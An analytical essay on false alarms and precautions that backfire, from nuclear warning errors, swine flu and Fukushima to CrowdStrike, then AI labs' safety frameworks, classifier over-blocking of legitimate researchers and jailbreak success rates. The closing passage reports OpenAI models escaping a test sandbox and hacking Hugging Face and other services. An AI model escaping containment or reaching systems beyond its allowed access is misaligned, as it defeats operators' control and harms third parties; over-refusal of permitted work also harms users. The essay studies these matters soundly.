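Fewer false alarms would help people who have lost trust, but would do little for a family that has spent every night for a month in a basement because of real attacks. That family needs shorter alerts that cover a smaller area. Similarly, a laboratory could send each alarm only to the people who can act on it and rotate the staff who check alarms.

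### False warnings of nuclear attack

On 9 November 1979, screens at American command centres showed a large Soviet missile attack. Fighters took off, and the president's emergency command plane took off without him. Officers checked the satellites and radars directly and found no missiles. Somebody had fed a training scenario into the live warning system.

The following June, the screens again showed missiles, in numbers that kept changing, and bomber crews started their engines. The displays at different command centres did not match, and the satellites and radars again detected no missiles. Engineers traced the fault to a computer chip that cost less than a dollar.

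On 26 September 1983, Soviet satellites reported one missile launch from the United States and then four more. Stanislav Petrov, the officer on duty, told his superiors it was a false alarm. He thought a real attack would involve far more than five missiles, he didn't fully trust the new satellites, and ground radar had not confirmed the launches. The satellites had registered sunlight reflected from clouds as missile exhaust.

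In the two American cases, officers had a second source of information and enough time to check it. Petrov had less information and relied partly on his own judgement. The American system also handled alarms in stages. A few officers assessed most alarms in a short conference, and only serious ones went to more senior commanders. A Senate report counted about 3,700 minor alarms in eighteen months, far too many for a president to consider.

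None of the three alarms caused an attack, but the American ones led the military to launch aircraft and put nuclear crews on higher alert, which can cause accidents. Soviet forces might also have noticed the activity and mistaken it for preparation for an attack. After the 1979 alarm, the Soviet leader Leonid Brezhnev wrote to President Jimmy Carter to complain about the danger.

The public never had to respond to those alarms, but it did have to respond to one in Hawaii. Just after eight in the morning on 13 January 2018, the state's emergency agency sent a phone alert saying that a ballistic missile was on its way and that this was not a drill. An employee had mistaken an exercise for a real attack. The military knew within minutes that there was no missile, but the agency had no correction ready and took 38 minutes to send one.

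During that time people hid in bathtubs and phoned their families to say goodbye, and some parents put their children down storm drains. One man who had a heart attack that morning later sued the state. Afterwards the agency required two people to approve an alert and prepared a cancellation message in advance. The agency could have taken both of these cheap measures before the mistake.

### Warnings about AI

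In February 2019 OpenAI announced GPT-2, a model that could write several paragraphs of plausible text. OpenAI released only a small version at first because it feared people would use the full model for fake news, spam and impersonation. It released larger versions over the following months, and the full model in November, after finding no strong evidence of misuse. This approach became known as staged release.

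Many researchers accused OpenAI of exaggerating the danger of GPT-2 to get publicity. The model was weak by later standards. Delaying its release also made it harder for outsiders to study, and two graduate students published a copy of similar size before OpenAI released the original.

Still, the episode was only partly a false alarm. OpenAI had said it was unsure about the danger and was partly testing a way of releasing models. The warning was wrong about how much harm this model would do, but people did later use stronger models for spam and propaganda, so it was roughly right about where the technology was going. Companies can avoid some confusion by saying whether a warning concerns the model they have just built or the ones they expect to build in two years.

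The episode still gave sceptics an example to cite when a company says a model is too dangerous to release. Israel's alert in the spring of 1973 similarly strengthened the standing of the intelligence chief who had dismissed it.

There is little sign that repeated warnings have made the public less worried about AI. In 2021, 37% of American adults told the Pew Research Center that they were more concerned than excited about the growing use of AI. That figure rose to 52% in 2023 and was 50% in 2025. Hundreds of researchers and executives signed a statement about the risk of extinction from AI in 2023, but ChatGPT had been released in late 2022, so the warnings may have had little to do with the rise.

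In an experiment, Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi of the University of Zurich gave people in the United States and Britain different news stories about AI. Those who read about catastrophic risks became more worried about them but no less worried about nearer harms such as bias. However, the experiment tested the effect of reading one set of warnings, while alert fatigue comes from hearing many over several years.

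Worry is also a poor measure of compliance. People can tell a pollster that they are concerned and then do nothing, and the study by Trainor and colleagues found little connection between impressions and actions. Most people have no obvious way to respond to a general warning about AI. Alert fatigue is a more immediate danger among the few hundred officials, engineers and security staff who would have to act. A minister who has been warned about six dangerous models in a year, all of which turned out to be manageable, may well give the seventh less attention.

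### Better ways to warn

Stating a probability is the remedy with the best evidence. In LeClerc and Joslyn's experiment, it improved both compliance and decisions, while slightly reducing false alarms improved neither. *Cry Wolf or Equivocate?* describes a game in which players could pay to avoid a possible loss. Players were more likely to take a precaution they would normally skip when given a probability than when given a flat recommendation. False alarms did more harm to flat recommendations because those had sounded certain. Forecasts that gave both a probability and a recommendation had most of the advantages of each.

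In an online survey for *Lives Saved versus Time Lost*, Ugarov (2023) asked Americans what they would do at different probabilities of a tornado. Of the respondents, 59% said they would take shelter or at least look for more information at a probability of 10%. Ugarov estimates that replacing yes-or-no warnings with probabilities would be worth another $76m to $139m a year, nearly doubling the benefit of the present system. The answers are hypothetical, but they suggest people are much more willing to respond to low probabilities than Roulston and Smith's simplest model assumes.

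For an AI threat, a ministry would have to give a range instead of a single probability, and it should also tell people what to do. "There is a 1% to 5% chance of a large cyberattack this year, so keep three days of water and some cash" is more useful than saying the threat is serious.

Graded alerts help overloaded people save their effort for the worst threats. Ukrainians have made a rough grading system of their own. BB.lv's *In Ukraine Mobile Alerts Are Rarely Used* (2026) quotes a Kyiv resident who has silenced the official app and uses Telegram, a messaging service, to see whether an alert means a few distant drones or a major attack. In 2022, people responded to alerts about 50% more strongly on days when the government had also issued a nationwide warning based on credible intelligence. Those warnings were probably effective partly because they were rare. If officials put every threat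 at the top level, people will soon treat that level as normal.

A second independent signal can remove most false alarms. In the example of the 10,000 models, suppose the laboratory gives every flagged model another test with the same accuracy, and the two tests make their mistakes independently. About 162 dangerous models and 25 harmless ones would fail both, so 87% of the remaining alarms would be real. But the laboratory would miss 19% of the dangerous models instead of 10%.

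The tests also have to fail for different reasons. GIT Sicherheit's *Fire Alarm Technology* explains that some fire alarms sound only when two detectors are triggered, but that this helps less if both work on the same principle, because steam can set off both. If the second test in the example repeated half of the first one's false alarms, only about 40% of the remaining alarms would be real. Two sets of biology exam questions would probably share many mistakes, more than an exam and a laboratory trial with novices would.

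A laboratory can avoid some of the extra misses by responding in steps. After one alarm, it could add monitoring and delay the release for a week, which causes little disruption, and reserve a long halt for cases where a second test also raises an alarm. This works only if the second test finishes before the harm begins.

There is little evidence that explaining a false alarm afterwards helps, though it seems sensible and takes little effort. Trainor and colleagues found that 41% of people defined a false alarm as a reasonable warning that didn't come true, and 35% as a warning without good cause. The US National Weather Service had no routine way to tell people which kind had just occurred. *Cry Wolf or Equivocate?* found that explaining how the risk led to a recommendation was no substitute for giving the probability, but it tested explanations given with the forecast, not after a mistake.

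People can also forgive false alarms. In October 2024 Israel's earthquake system mistook a planned military explosion for an earthquake and sent an alert to more than a million people. *Monitoring public reaction to an unnecessary earthquake early warning alert* (Yagoda-Biran, Nof and Zwebner, 2026) reports that most of the 1,043 people surveyed soon afterwards still wanted the alerts and intended to follow them. Respondents were less tolerant of false earthquake alerts than of false missile alerts. This was the system's first public alert, so the survey can't show how people would feel after repeated false alerts.

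Quiet preparation avoids alert fatigue because it doesn't need the public to respond. A hospital can patch its computers and a ministry can buy masks without announcing an emergency, and neither has to repeat the work each time someone raises an alarm. For a threat whose probability may stay at a few percent for years, this is usually a better use of money than a public campaign. But officials can use quiet preparation as an excuse to withhold a warning that people need, as critics accused Ukraine's government of doing before the 2022 invasion. If people could protect themselves by leaving a city or keeping some cash at home, they should hear about the risk.

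Poor detectors also change what is worth preparing. *Optimizing Preventive and Reactive Defense Resource Allocation with Uncertain Sensor Signals* (Shojaeighadikolaei, Xu and Paarporn, 2025) models a defender who divides a fixed budget between keeping attackers out of its computers and cleaning up afterwards. The less accurate the alarms are, the more the defender should save for cleaning up, because some of the cleanup will be wasted on computers that nobody attacked. The result comes from a simplified model, but a hospital can easily apply it by keeping backups offline and practising how to restore them.

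## Defensive measures that did more harm than the threat

False alarms mostly waste people's time and try their patience, but a defensive measure can also injure or kill people directly, as bombers on airborne nuclear alert did when they crashed. The break-even formula includes this damage as D. Officials have to estimate D before they act, and past cases are the best guide to how large it can be.

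A fair comparison weighs the damage a measure did against the harm it prevented. People often use the harm the threat still caused instead, which is easier to count but may be small only because the measure worked.

### A vaccine against a pandemic that never came

In early 1976 a new influenza virus infected more than 200 recruits at Fort Dix, an army base in New Jersey, and killed one. It resembled the 1918 virus, which had killed tens of millions of people. In *Reflections on the 1976 Swine Flu Vaccination Program* (2006), David Sencer, then director of the Center for Disease Control (CDC), and Donald Millar, who ran the vaccination programme, describe what officials believed. Nobody under 50 had antibodies to the virus, and experts thought a pandemic could come at any time. Flu vaccines had a good safety record, and for once there was time to make one before the winter.

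The manufacturers had just finished that year's normal vaccine, which they grew in fertilised eggs. They were about to slaughter the roosters, and restarting production after that would have taken months. Sencer asked for a decision within two weeks. He wanted the government to buy enough vaccine for every American and offer it to everyone. One member of the CDC's expert committee wanted to make the vaccine but store it. President Gerald Ford chose the full programme.

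Clinics vaccinated 45 million people in ten weeks that autumn, and the swine flu epidemic never came. But doctors began to report that some vaccinated people had developed Guillain–Barré syndrome, an illness in which the immune system attacks the nerves, sometimes causing paralysis. Officials suspended the programme on 16 December.

*Guillain-Barre syndrome following vaccination in the National Influenza Immunization Program, United States* (1979) counted 532 cases among recently vaccinated people. Some of them would have fallen ill anyway. The study estimated just under one extra case per 100,000 vaccinations, or roughly 400 in all. Around 30 of the vaccinated patients died.

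The evidence linking the illness to the vaccine is fairly strong. The illness was more common among vaccinated people in every adult age group, and most of the extra cases began within five weeks of the injection. NEJM Clinician reports that the risk in the six weeks after vaccination was four to eight times the normal level. Researchers found either no increase or about one extra case per million with later flu vaccines. Sencer and Millar still call the cause unclear. The CDC was looking unusually hard for cases, but that can't easily explain why they clustered so soon after the injection.

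The vaccine therefore did more harm than the virus, but that doesn't prove the decision was wrong. Suppose a pandemic would have killed 70,000 Americans, about as many as the one in 1957, and the 45 million vaccinations would have saved 10,000 of them. With about 30 deaths from the vaccine, the programme would have saved lives on average if the chance of a pandemic was above 0.3%. Few experts in March 1976 would have put the chance lower.

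In the *Reflections* chapter of *The Swine Flu Affair*, the official inquiry, Neustadt and Fineberg (1978) criticise Sencer for presenting two decisions with different deadlines as one. The government had to decide quickly whether to make the vaccine, but it could have waited to decide whether to inject it. It could have announced that vaccination would begin after a second outbreak of a certain size. Some sceptical state officials said later that they could have planned a campaign and vaccinated people within two months of such an outbreak.

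Sencer and Millar answer that flu might have spread faster than any such campaign. If waiting would have halved the lives saved, then vaccinating at once was the better choice, counting only deaths, if the chance of a pandemic was above about 0.6%. So Sencer's plan was defensible in March, but it was much harder to defend by October, because winter in the southern hemisphere had passed without swine flu. According to Neustadt and Fineberg, Ford had no grounds to reconsider over the summer, since nobody had told him what evidence should change the plan.

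### Moving people out of danger

On 11 March 2011 an earthquake and tsunami disabled the cooling systems of Japan's Fukushima Daiichi nuclear power plant. The next day the government ordered everyone within 20 km to leave, without knowing how much radiation the reactors would release. More than 150,000 people eventually moved, according to *Implications of the evacuation of hospitalized patients in a nuclear emergency*. The hurried evacuation by bus interrupted the medical care of hospital patients and nursing-home residents. More than 50 hospital patients died during the journey or soon afterwards, from causes such as hypothermia and kidney failure.

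Of 328 residents who left five nursing homes after the Fukushima Daiichi accident, 75 died by the end of the year, according to research cited in *Long-term outcomes of patients evacuated from hospitals near the Fukushima Daiichi*. Because many nursing home residents die in any year, Nomura, Gilmour and colleagues (2013) compared death rates at those homes before and after the disaster in *Mortality Risk amongst Nursing Home Residents Evacuated after the Fukushima Nuclear Accident*. The rate was 2.7 times as high afterwards. It nearly tripled at one home but did not rise at another, so how staff moved and cared for residents probably mattered a great deal. *Public health after a nuclear disaster* describes a later study of 1,215 elderly residents of care facilities, in which those who left at the time of the disaster were 3.37 times as likely to die as those who stayed (plausible range 1.7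 to 6.8).

Japan's government has attributed one death to radiation from the accident, that of a plant worker with lung cancer. But the evacuation helped keep that number low. In 2012 John Ten Hoeve and Mark Jacobson of Stanford University estimated that it prevented at most 245 deaths from radiation.

*Was the Risk from Nursing-Home Evacuation after the Fukushima Accident Higher* reports that officials attributed more than 1,700 deaths in Fukushima Prefecture to indirect effects of the disaster, mainly the stress of living as evacuees. Some of those people had lost their homes to the earthquake or the tsunami, so the evacuation order didn't cause every death. But if it caused more than about one in seven of the deaths, it killed more people than it saved.

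The comparison is clearer for nursing homes. The same study estimated that the hurried evacuation reduced the life expectancy of residents and staff more than a radiation dose of 100 millisieverts, the top of the international range for emergencies, would have. A well-prepared evacuation would have reduced it very little. The residents would probably have been safer staying indoors until ambulances and hospital beds were ready, although that would have required staff and supplies to remain in a place that everyone else was leaving.

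Hurricane Rita approached Texas in September 2005, less than a month after Hurricane Katrina had killed well over a thousand people further east. For a time, forecasters expected Rita to strike near Houston as an extremely powerful storm. According to Baker's *Reflection on Lessons Learned* (2017), nearly 3.7 million people left, in the largest emergency evacuation in American history. Sippel, Beckman and colleagues, who interviewed 120 residents of the Texas coast, attribute the scale of the evacuation to uncertain forecasts and the aftermath of Katrina.

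The roads out of Houston could not carry everyone who was evacuating. The inbound lanes stayed almost empty for more than a day because officials had to barricade over 100 ramps before they could open those lanes to outbound traffic. People died of heatstroke in stationary cars. Texas Tribune's *Charting a Better Exit Strategy for Fragile Populations* recounts that a bus carrying nursing-home residents caught fire in its fifteenth hour on the road, and 23 people died.

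Rita then turned and hit a less populated area near the Louisiana border. Public Health Watch (2026) reports that 107 people died in the evacuation and that the storm killed six Texans. The Texas Tribune's *Will Another Traffic Nightmare Precede the Next Big Storm?* reports a smaller gap, with 73 of 139 deaths occurring before the storm reached Texas. By either count, the evacuation accounts for at least half of the deaths.

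This is weak evidence that people should have stayed. Hurricane Rita itself killed few Texans, partly because so many had left and partly because it missed the cities. In 1900 a hurricane killed at least 6,000 people in Galveston, which Rita had seemed likely to hit.

Even on the higher count, only about one evacuee in 35,000 died. Leaving was sensible for anyone who faced a greater risk than that by staying, which surely included people on Galveston Island. It probably did not include people in solid houses many miles inland, but many of them left too and filled the roads ahead of those who most needed to escape. The journey was much more dangerous than average for nursing-home residents who depended on oxygen. When Hurricane Ike threatened the same coast in 2008, officials told people in certain postcodes to leave and asked most others to stay at home.

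### Switching to something more dangerous

After the attacks of 11 September 2001, many Americans stopped flying. Gigerenzer (2006), in *Out of the Frying Pan into the Fire*, points out that driving 12 miles is about as likely to kill someone as a nonstop flight across the country. He compared the number of fatal road crashes in each month with the average for that month from 1996 to 2000. Until August 2001 the numbers were nearly the same. They were above average in each of the twelve months after the attacks, and Gigerenzer estimated that 1,595 more people than usual died on the roads in that time, compared with the 256 passengers on the four hijacked planes.

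Other researchers disputed this, and *Terrorism, dread risk and bicycle accidents* (Ayton, Murray and Hampton, 2019) reviews the debate. Su and colleagues noted in 2009 that American driving had been growing by about 2.9% a year for decades, so the 2.9% rise Gigerenzer reported for late 2001 was normal. They found a significant increase in road deaths only in the north-east, and thought stress was making people there drive badly.

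Gaissmaier and Gigerenzer (2012) replied in *9/11, Act II* with figures for each state. Monthly driving per inhabitant rose by an average of 27 miles in the last three months of 2001, compared with 10 in the same months of earlier years. Road deaths rose most where driving rose most, and being close to New York made no clear difference, a pattern that is hard to explain by stress.

*Driving fatalities after 9/11* (Blalock, Kadiyali and Simon, 2009) controlled for weather, road conditions and long-term trends. It estimated 327 extra driving deaths a month in late 2001, nearly three times Gigerenzer's figure for the same period, and as many as 2,300 in all. Some people almost certainly died because they drove instead of flying, but the number is very uncertain.

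These deaths are more usefully compared with the danger of flying in the year after the attacks than with the deaths on the hijacked planes, which driving in 2002 could not have prevented. Michael Sivak and Michael Flannagan, the source of Gigerenzer's 12-mile figure, calculated that terrorists would have had to repeat the attacks about once a month to make flying as dangerous as driving. Most travellers could not have known this, though the government could have publicised it.

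The government also made flying less convenient. During 2002, airports began screening all checked bags, some earlier than others, and *The Impact of Post-9/11 Airport Security Measures* (Blalock, Kadiyali and Simon, 2007) compared those that had started with those that hadn't. Screening reduced the number of passengers beginning a journey by about 6%. It had no effect on the number of passengers changing planes at the same airports, who did not have to go through it, so the inconvenience was very probably the cause.

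The effect on road deaths is less certain. Blalock and colleagues estimated that screening prevented 3.2 million trips in the last three months of 2002, with an average of 2.7 flights each. From their study of the period after the attacks, they assumed 15 extra road deaths for every million flights that passengers didn't take:

3.2 × 2.7 × 15 ≈ 129 deaths

Mueller and Stewart's figure of 500 or more deaths a year is about four times as large. It would be right only if passengers had stayed away permanently, and Blalock and colleagues couldn't measure whether they did.

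Fear did less harm where people had safer alternatives. After bombs killed 191 people on trains in Madrid in 2004, Spaniards used trains less for two months, but road traffic and road deaths also fell. After the London bombings of 2005, Ayton and colleagues found 7% fewer underground journeys and about 11% more bicycle journeys than expected. Over six months, there were 214 more cyclist casualties than expected, but car casualties did not rise. A laboratory that withdraws an AI model should ask what its customers will use instead, because the withdrawal could increase the danger if they move to a model with weaker safeguards.

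Japan made a similar switch after the Fukushima accident. Nuclear power had supplied more than a quarter of the country's electricity. The other reactors shut down one by one for routine inspections, and the authorities did not let them restart. They feared that another earthquake could cause a second accident, which was a reasonable worry at the time. By May 2012 no reactors were running. Power companies burned more imported fossil fuel, and electricity prices rose by as much as 38% in some regions.

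After the 2011 Fukushima accident, Japan shut down its nuclear plants and electricity prices rose. *Be Cautious with the Precautionary Principle* (Neidell, Uchida and Veronesi, 2019) found that people in 21 large cities used less electricity because of the higher prices, and that more of them died in very cold weather, presumably because they heated their homes less. It estimates 1,280 extra deaths in those cities between 2011 and 2014. The cities contain 28% of Japan's population, so the national total would be about 4,600 if people elsewhere reacted in the same way.

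Nobody can count the accidents that the closures prevented. On these figures, the closures would have had to prevent almost three accidents in four years, each causing as many indirect deaths as Fukushima, to prevent more deaths than they caused. That seems very unlikely, although an accident upwind of Tokyo could have been far worse. The estimate of extra deaths is less certain than the one for the swine flu vaccine. The government was urging people to save electricity at the time, so prices may not explain the whole change. But the estimate also leaves out deaths from the pollution caused by burning extra fossil fuel.

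### A faulty update to a shared defence

Many large organisations protect their computers with Falcon, a program from the American company CrowdStrike. Falcon runs inside the core of the Windows operating system, so it can watch everything and start before an attacker's software does. CrowdStrike regularly sends it small files that describe new methods of attack.

On 19 July 2024 CrowdStrike sent its Falcon security software a file meant to detect attackers who misuse the channels through which programs exchange data. CrowdStrike's *External Technical Root Cause Analysis* (2024) explains that the file required Falcon to compare 21 pieces of information, but Falcon supplied only 20. Earlier files had accepted any value for the 21st, so Falcon had never needed to read it. The new file required a particular value, so Falcon tried to read past the end of its list, and Windows crashed. The company's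 tests had missed the mismatch because they also accepted any value for the 21st item.

The CrowdStrike update crashed more than 8.5 million computers, according to Vumetric's *CrowdStrike engages external experts, details causes of massive outage* (2024). Airlines cancelled flights, and banks and hospitals lost access to their systems. The insurance firm Parametrix estimated that the 500 largest American companies, excluding Microsoft, lost $5.4bn. CrowdStrike withdrew the file after 78 minutes, but technicians still had to repair many of the machines by hand. It took ten days to get about 99% of them back online.

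Nobody disputes the cause of the outage, so the harm done by this one file can be compared with the threat it addressed more confidently than usual. There is no sign that attackers would have done anything like $5.4bn of damage while CrowdStrike tested the file on a few machines. The incident is much weaker evidence against Falcon as a whole, which may have stopped many attacks over the years.

CrowdStrike now sends each file to a small group of computers before releasing it more widely, and customers can choose when to install it. If it had sent the faulty file to 1% of the affected computers first, about 85,000 would have crashed. A slower release leaves customers unprotected against a new attack for a little longer, but that is usually a much smaller risk. AI companies that all relied on the same filter for dangerous requests would need similar precautions, because one bad update could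 block millions of harmless users or let dangerous requests through at every company.

### Was it an overreaction?

Critics called the swine flu programme a fiasco within days of its suspension. Sencer and Millar still defended it thirty years later, writing that when lives are at stake it is better to overreact than to do too little. Neither side was entirely neutral. Joseph Califano, the health secretary who commissioned Neustadt and Fineberg's inquiry, had dismissed Sencer. Neustadt and Fineberg admit to writing in "the hopeful light of hindsight".

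A fairer test than the outcome is whether people at the time could have had nearly the same protection with much less damage. CrowdStrike's update clearly fails this test, because staged releases were already common in the software industry. The baggage screening rules also do badly. A few airports avoided delays by installing machines that scanned bags after passengers had handed them over, but Congress's deadline left most airports no time to do the same. The general evacuation around Fukushima does better, since officials had only hours to decide and no reliable forecast of the radiation, but the hurried removal of bedridden patients is harder to excuse.

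Successful preparation is just as difficult to judge, because the disaster doesn't happen. The best-known example is the Year 2000 problem. Many computer programs stored only the last two digits of the year and could treat 2000 as 1900. Engineers feared that banks, power stations and air traffic control would fail at midnight on 31 December 1999. Estimates of worldwide spending on repairs range from $300bn to $600bn, including about $100bn in the United States. Very little failed, and many people decided that the danger had been imaginary.

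The year 2000 date faults were real. In the late 1990s some shops' card readers rejected credit cards that expired in 2000. At a hospital laboratory in Sheffield, England, a computer that nobody had properly repaired miscalculated the ages of pregnant women for several months in 2000. More than 150 of them received wrong estimates of their chance of having a baby with Down's syndrome.

It is less clear that the Y2K repairs were worth their cost. Italy, South Korea and Russia started late and spent far less than the United States or Britain, but had few serious failures. In 2005 the Australian economist John Quiggin argued from such comparisons that much of the spending was unnecessary, and that organisations could have repaired most of their systems after they failed. Defenders of the spending reply that some of those countries depended less on computers and that all of them benefited from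 work done elsewhere. For example, a bank in Milan might have avoided failures because it ran American software that its makers had already repaired, so its lack of trouble would not show that the makers' spending was wasted.

Italy and South Korea were modern economies, though, so their experience suggests that the most cautious countries checked too much. Suppose it costs $5,000 to check a system, and one system in 20 has a serious fault. If a fault in an office program would cause $20,000 of disruption, the average loss from not checking is $1,000, so it is cheaper not to check. If a fault in a payment network would cost $10m, the average loss is $500,000, so checking is well worth the $5,000. The countries that spent most probably checked many office programs as thoroughly as payment networks.

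Engineers fixing the Year 2000 bug could also find out what their work had prevented by setting the clock forward on a copy of an unrepaired system and seeing whether it failed. An organisation that kept the results could use them to answer critics in January 2000. An AI laboratory can do something similar by recording the requests its safeguards block and trying a sample of them, under tight security, on a copy of the model without those safeguards.

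### Warning signs

These cases are famous because something went wrong, or because nothing went wrong after enormous spending, so we can't use them to estimate how often precautions backfire. They are more useful for showing what to check beforehand.

| Measure | One step for everyone, hard to undo | No small trial | No plan to stop | Harm to people with no say |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Swine flu vaccination | Yes | No | Partly | Partly |
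| Fukushima evacuation | Yes | Yes | Partly | Yes |
| Flight from Rita | No | Yes | Yes | Partly |
| Driving after the 2001 attacks | No | Yes | No | Partly |
| Baggage screening | No | No | Yes | Yes |
| Japan's reactor closures | No | No | Yes | Yes |
| CrowdStrike's update | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
| Year 2000 repairs | No | No | No | Mostly no |

A measure that reaches everyone at once leaves no time to learn from the first people it harms. The reactors, by contrast, shut down one at a time, and the authorities could have restarted them. The closures still did harm for years, because being able to reverse a measure helps only if somebody considers doing so.

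A small trial can also miss the harm. Before the swine flu campaign, researchers ran the largest field trials of flu vaccine yet attempted. If the vaccine caused one extra case of Guillain–Barré syndrome per 100,000 people, a trial of 10,000 would have had about a 90% chance of finding none. Pausing for several weeks after the first two million vaccinations would have been much more informative, because about 20 extra cases would have appeared on top of the five or so normally expected. The staggered start of baggage screening was almost an experiment, but researchers didn't use it to measure the harm until years later.

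The reactor shutdowns are the clearest example of a measure with no plan for ending it. Each reactor stayed shut by default, so the authorities never had to justify another winter without it. Japan's new nuclear regulator did not issue its safety rules until July 2013, and the first reactor to meet them restarted in August 2015. CrowdStrike, by contrast, stopped sending out its faulty file within 78 minutes, but by then almost everyone had received it. A plan for ending a measure is therefore much more useful when the measure spreads gradually.

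Some measures with several of these signs turn out well. On 11 September 2001, American air traffic controllers ordered about 4,500 aircraft to land at the nearest suitable airport. Nobody had tried this before, and there was no date for reopening the airspace, but every aircraft that had not been hijacked landed safely. The signs are a reason to check more carefully for possible damage, though in an emergency there may be only minutes to do so.

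Harm to people with no say is the easiest sign to overlook, because those people rarely take part in the planning. Drivers who avoided flying after 2001 mostly risked their own lives, and the people who queued for the swine flu vaccine had at least agreed to it, though nobody had told them about Guillain–Barré syndrome. The patients evacuated by bus at Fukushima had no choice. Planners could have estimated D much better by calling a few nursing homes beforehand to ask how long their residents could survive without care.

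## How AI companies set, pay for and lift precautions

AI companies also have to judge how much damage a precaution will do before they take it, because a change to a popular model can affect hundreds of millions of people. Their safety frameworks set out how they are supposed to decide. The latest version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) took effect in July 2026. Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), which covers Google DeepMind's models, dates from April 2026. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* is from April 2025, and the company has been rewriting it since August 2026.

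### From a threshold to a decision

Each framework starts with capability thresholds, which describe the abilities that would make a model seriously dangerous. Anthropic has two for chemical and biological weapons. A model reaches the lower one if it can significantly help people with basic technical training, such as an undergraduate science degree, make and use a weapon capable of catastrophic damage. It reaches the higher one if a well-funded team could use it instead of recruiting one of the few hundred specialists able to develop a new weapon with consequences at least as bad as those of Covid-19.

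The company then tests the model. Google sets an alert threshold below each danger level, low enough that a model triggers the alert if it might reach the danger level before the next full assessment. Safeguards that take months to build need this margin. But if a model triggers the alert and Google judges that it is still far from dangerous, Google may respond by changing the threshold, just when it has the most to gain from doing so.

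Anthropic used to specify its tests in advance. It stopped in October 2024, on the grounds that tests set in advance could miss new dangers or be too cautious about known ones. Instead, it began to require an argument that a model was far enough from the threshold. It also allowed six months between full assessments instead of three, because frequent testing had left too little time to test thoroughly. Both changes probably improved the tests, but they made it harder for an outsider to tell whether a model had failed one.

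When a model reaches or nears a threshold, the company adds safeguards. Some make the model's weights harder to steal, and others limit what users can get from the model. For its lower biological threshold, Anthropic uses classifiers, which are separate AI systems that read requests and answers and block dangerous ones. It also pays outsiders to find ways around the classifiers.

At Anthropic, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer then decide whether the model can go ahead. At OpenAI, an internal Safety Advisory Group recommends safeguards, the company's leaders accept or reject the advice, and a committee of the board oversees them. OpenAI's framework has two thresholds. A model that reaches High needs safeguards before release, and one that reaches Critical also needs them during development.

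Finally, the company reviews its decisions. Anthropic publishes a report on the risks of its models every three to six months and shows the full version to at least 200 employees. It has to bring in an outside reviewer only if its Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body with power over board appointments, asks for a review, or if a model can automate AI research and Anthropic has heavily redacted the report. The research organisation GovAI welcomes these reports in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* but points out that Anthropic is still largely reporting on itself. *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, an outside assessment, similarly criticises Google for relying on its own judgement, with limited accountability to anyone else.

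Companies can also change the thresholds. In July 2026 Anthropic clarified that it counts a model as having dramatically accelerated AI research when progress reaches double the earlier pace. If AI tools made researchers twice as productive but other sources of progress dried up, leaving the overall pace unchanged, Anthropic would not treat the threshold as crossed, because it wants to detect runaway self-improvement. That reason is fair, but the change also means that a company could depend on AI for most of its research without crossing this threshold. Anthropic's board has to approve such changes, and the company lists them in a public log, so outsiders can at least see them.

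### Safeguards before proof of danger

In May 2025, Anthropic tightened security around the weights of Claude Opus 4 and put classifiers on a narrow range of requests about chemical, biological and nuclear weapons, as a precaution it called provisional. OpenAI took a similar step on 17 July 2025, when it released ChatGPT agent, which browses the web and carries out tasks. OpenAI had no definitive evidence that the agent could help a novice cause severe biological harm, but treated it as having reached the High threshold. Coulton (2025), in *OpenAI*, reported that by December 2025 the company was planning as though any new model's cybersecurity capabilities might pose a high risk.

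Better evidence about mid-2025 models came later. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong and colleagues (2026) gave 153 novices a series of laboratory tasks that together resemble building a virus from its genetic code. About half could use AI models, and the rest had only the internet. In the AI group, 5.2% completed the core tasks, compared with 6.6% in the internet-only group.

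That is four people against five, so the trial could easily have missed a real effect. Even if AI had doubled the share of people who finished, a trial this size would probably have found no significant difference. The AI group did somewhat better on four of the five individual tasks. Hong and colleagues estimate that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range of 0.74 to 2.62 times.

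The trial is good evidence that the models of mid-2025 did not turn most novices into competent virologists. But it doesn't rule out that they would have helped a few unusually able people, and an attack might need only one. It is also weak evidence about later models. In its September 2026 system card (the safety report that accompanies a model), Anthropic treated Claude Opus 5.5 as having reached the lower biological threshold.

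In November 2026 Anthropic judged that Claude Mythos 5.2 had not reached the higher threshold. The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz agreed in *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (2026), but doubted that the tests behind such judgments would give advance warning of a sudden jump in ability. A trial with novices can't show whether a model has reached the higher threshold, because that threshold concerns well-funded teams of scientists. A realistic trial would have such a team try to develop a new weapon, which would itself be dangerous.

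The safeguards of 2025 probably prevented little in their first few months, if the trial's results are right. They were still a reasonable precaution. Anthropic would have had to wait nine months for those results, and by then newer models had replaced the ones in the trial. The following year it needed the same kind of classifier for Opus 5.5, and in the meantime its engineers had learned to run classifiers much more cheaply.

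### What a filter costs its users

Sharma and colleagues at Anthropic reported in *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) that an early version of their classifiers, from January 2025, reduced the success rate of attempts to get round the model's safeguards from 86% to 4.4% in an automated test. It also blocked an extra 0.38% of ordinary requests and needed 23.7% more computing. A year later, Anthropic reported that a new version refused only 0.05% of ordinary requests and needed about 1% more computing. The new version runs a quick check on every exchange and sends only suspicious ones to a classifier that needs more computing.

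For a service that handles a million requests a day, the improvement cuts the number of harmless requests blocked daily from 3,800 to about 500. Because dangerous requests are so rare, nearly all blocked requests are still likely to be harmless.

The average also doesn't show which users are wrongly blocked most often. A virologist's questions look much more like a weapon maker's than most people's do. Suppose one request in 1,000 comes from someone who studies infectious diseases, and those requests account for half of the mistakes. An average rate of 0.05% would then mean the classifier wrongly blocks a quarter of these researchers' requests.

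Companies try to reduce this harm by exempting people they have checked. Anthropic gives trusted users access without some of the classifiers. OpenAI offers its strongest tools for network defence and the life sciences only to vetted specialists, according to the Japanese news report *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (日本時事新聞, 2026). Vetting works well for a scientist at a famous university, but a student or a small laboratory in a poor country may find it harder to qualify. The companies could show how large the problem is by publishing how often they block biologists, alongside the average for all users.

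### OpenAI's pauses in 2026

In early July 2026, OpenAI's models escaped an isolated test environment while the company was testing how well they could hack. The models broke into part of OpenAI's research systems and into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) reports that the models also hacked four other services. OpenAI began handling the break-in as a security incident on 5 July and later called it a "warning shot".

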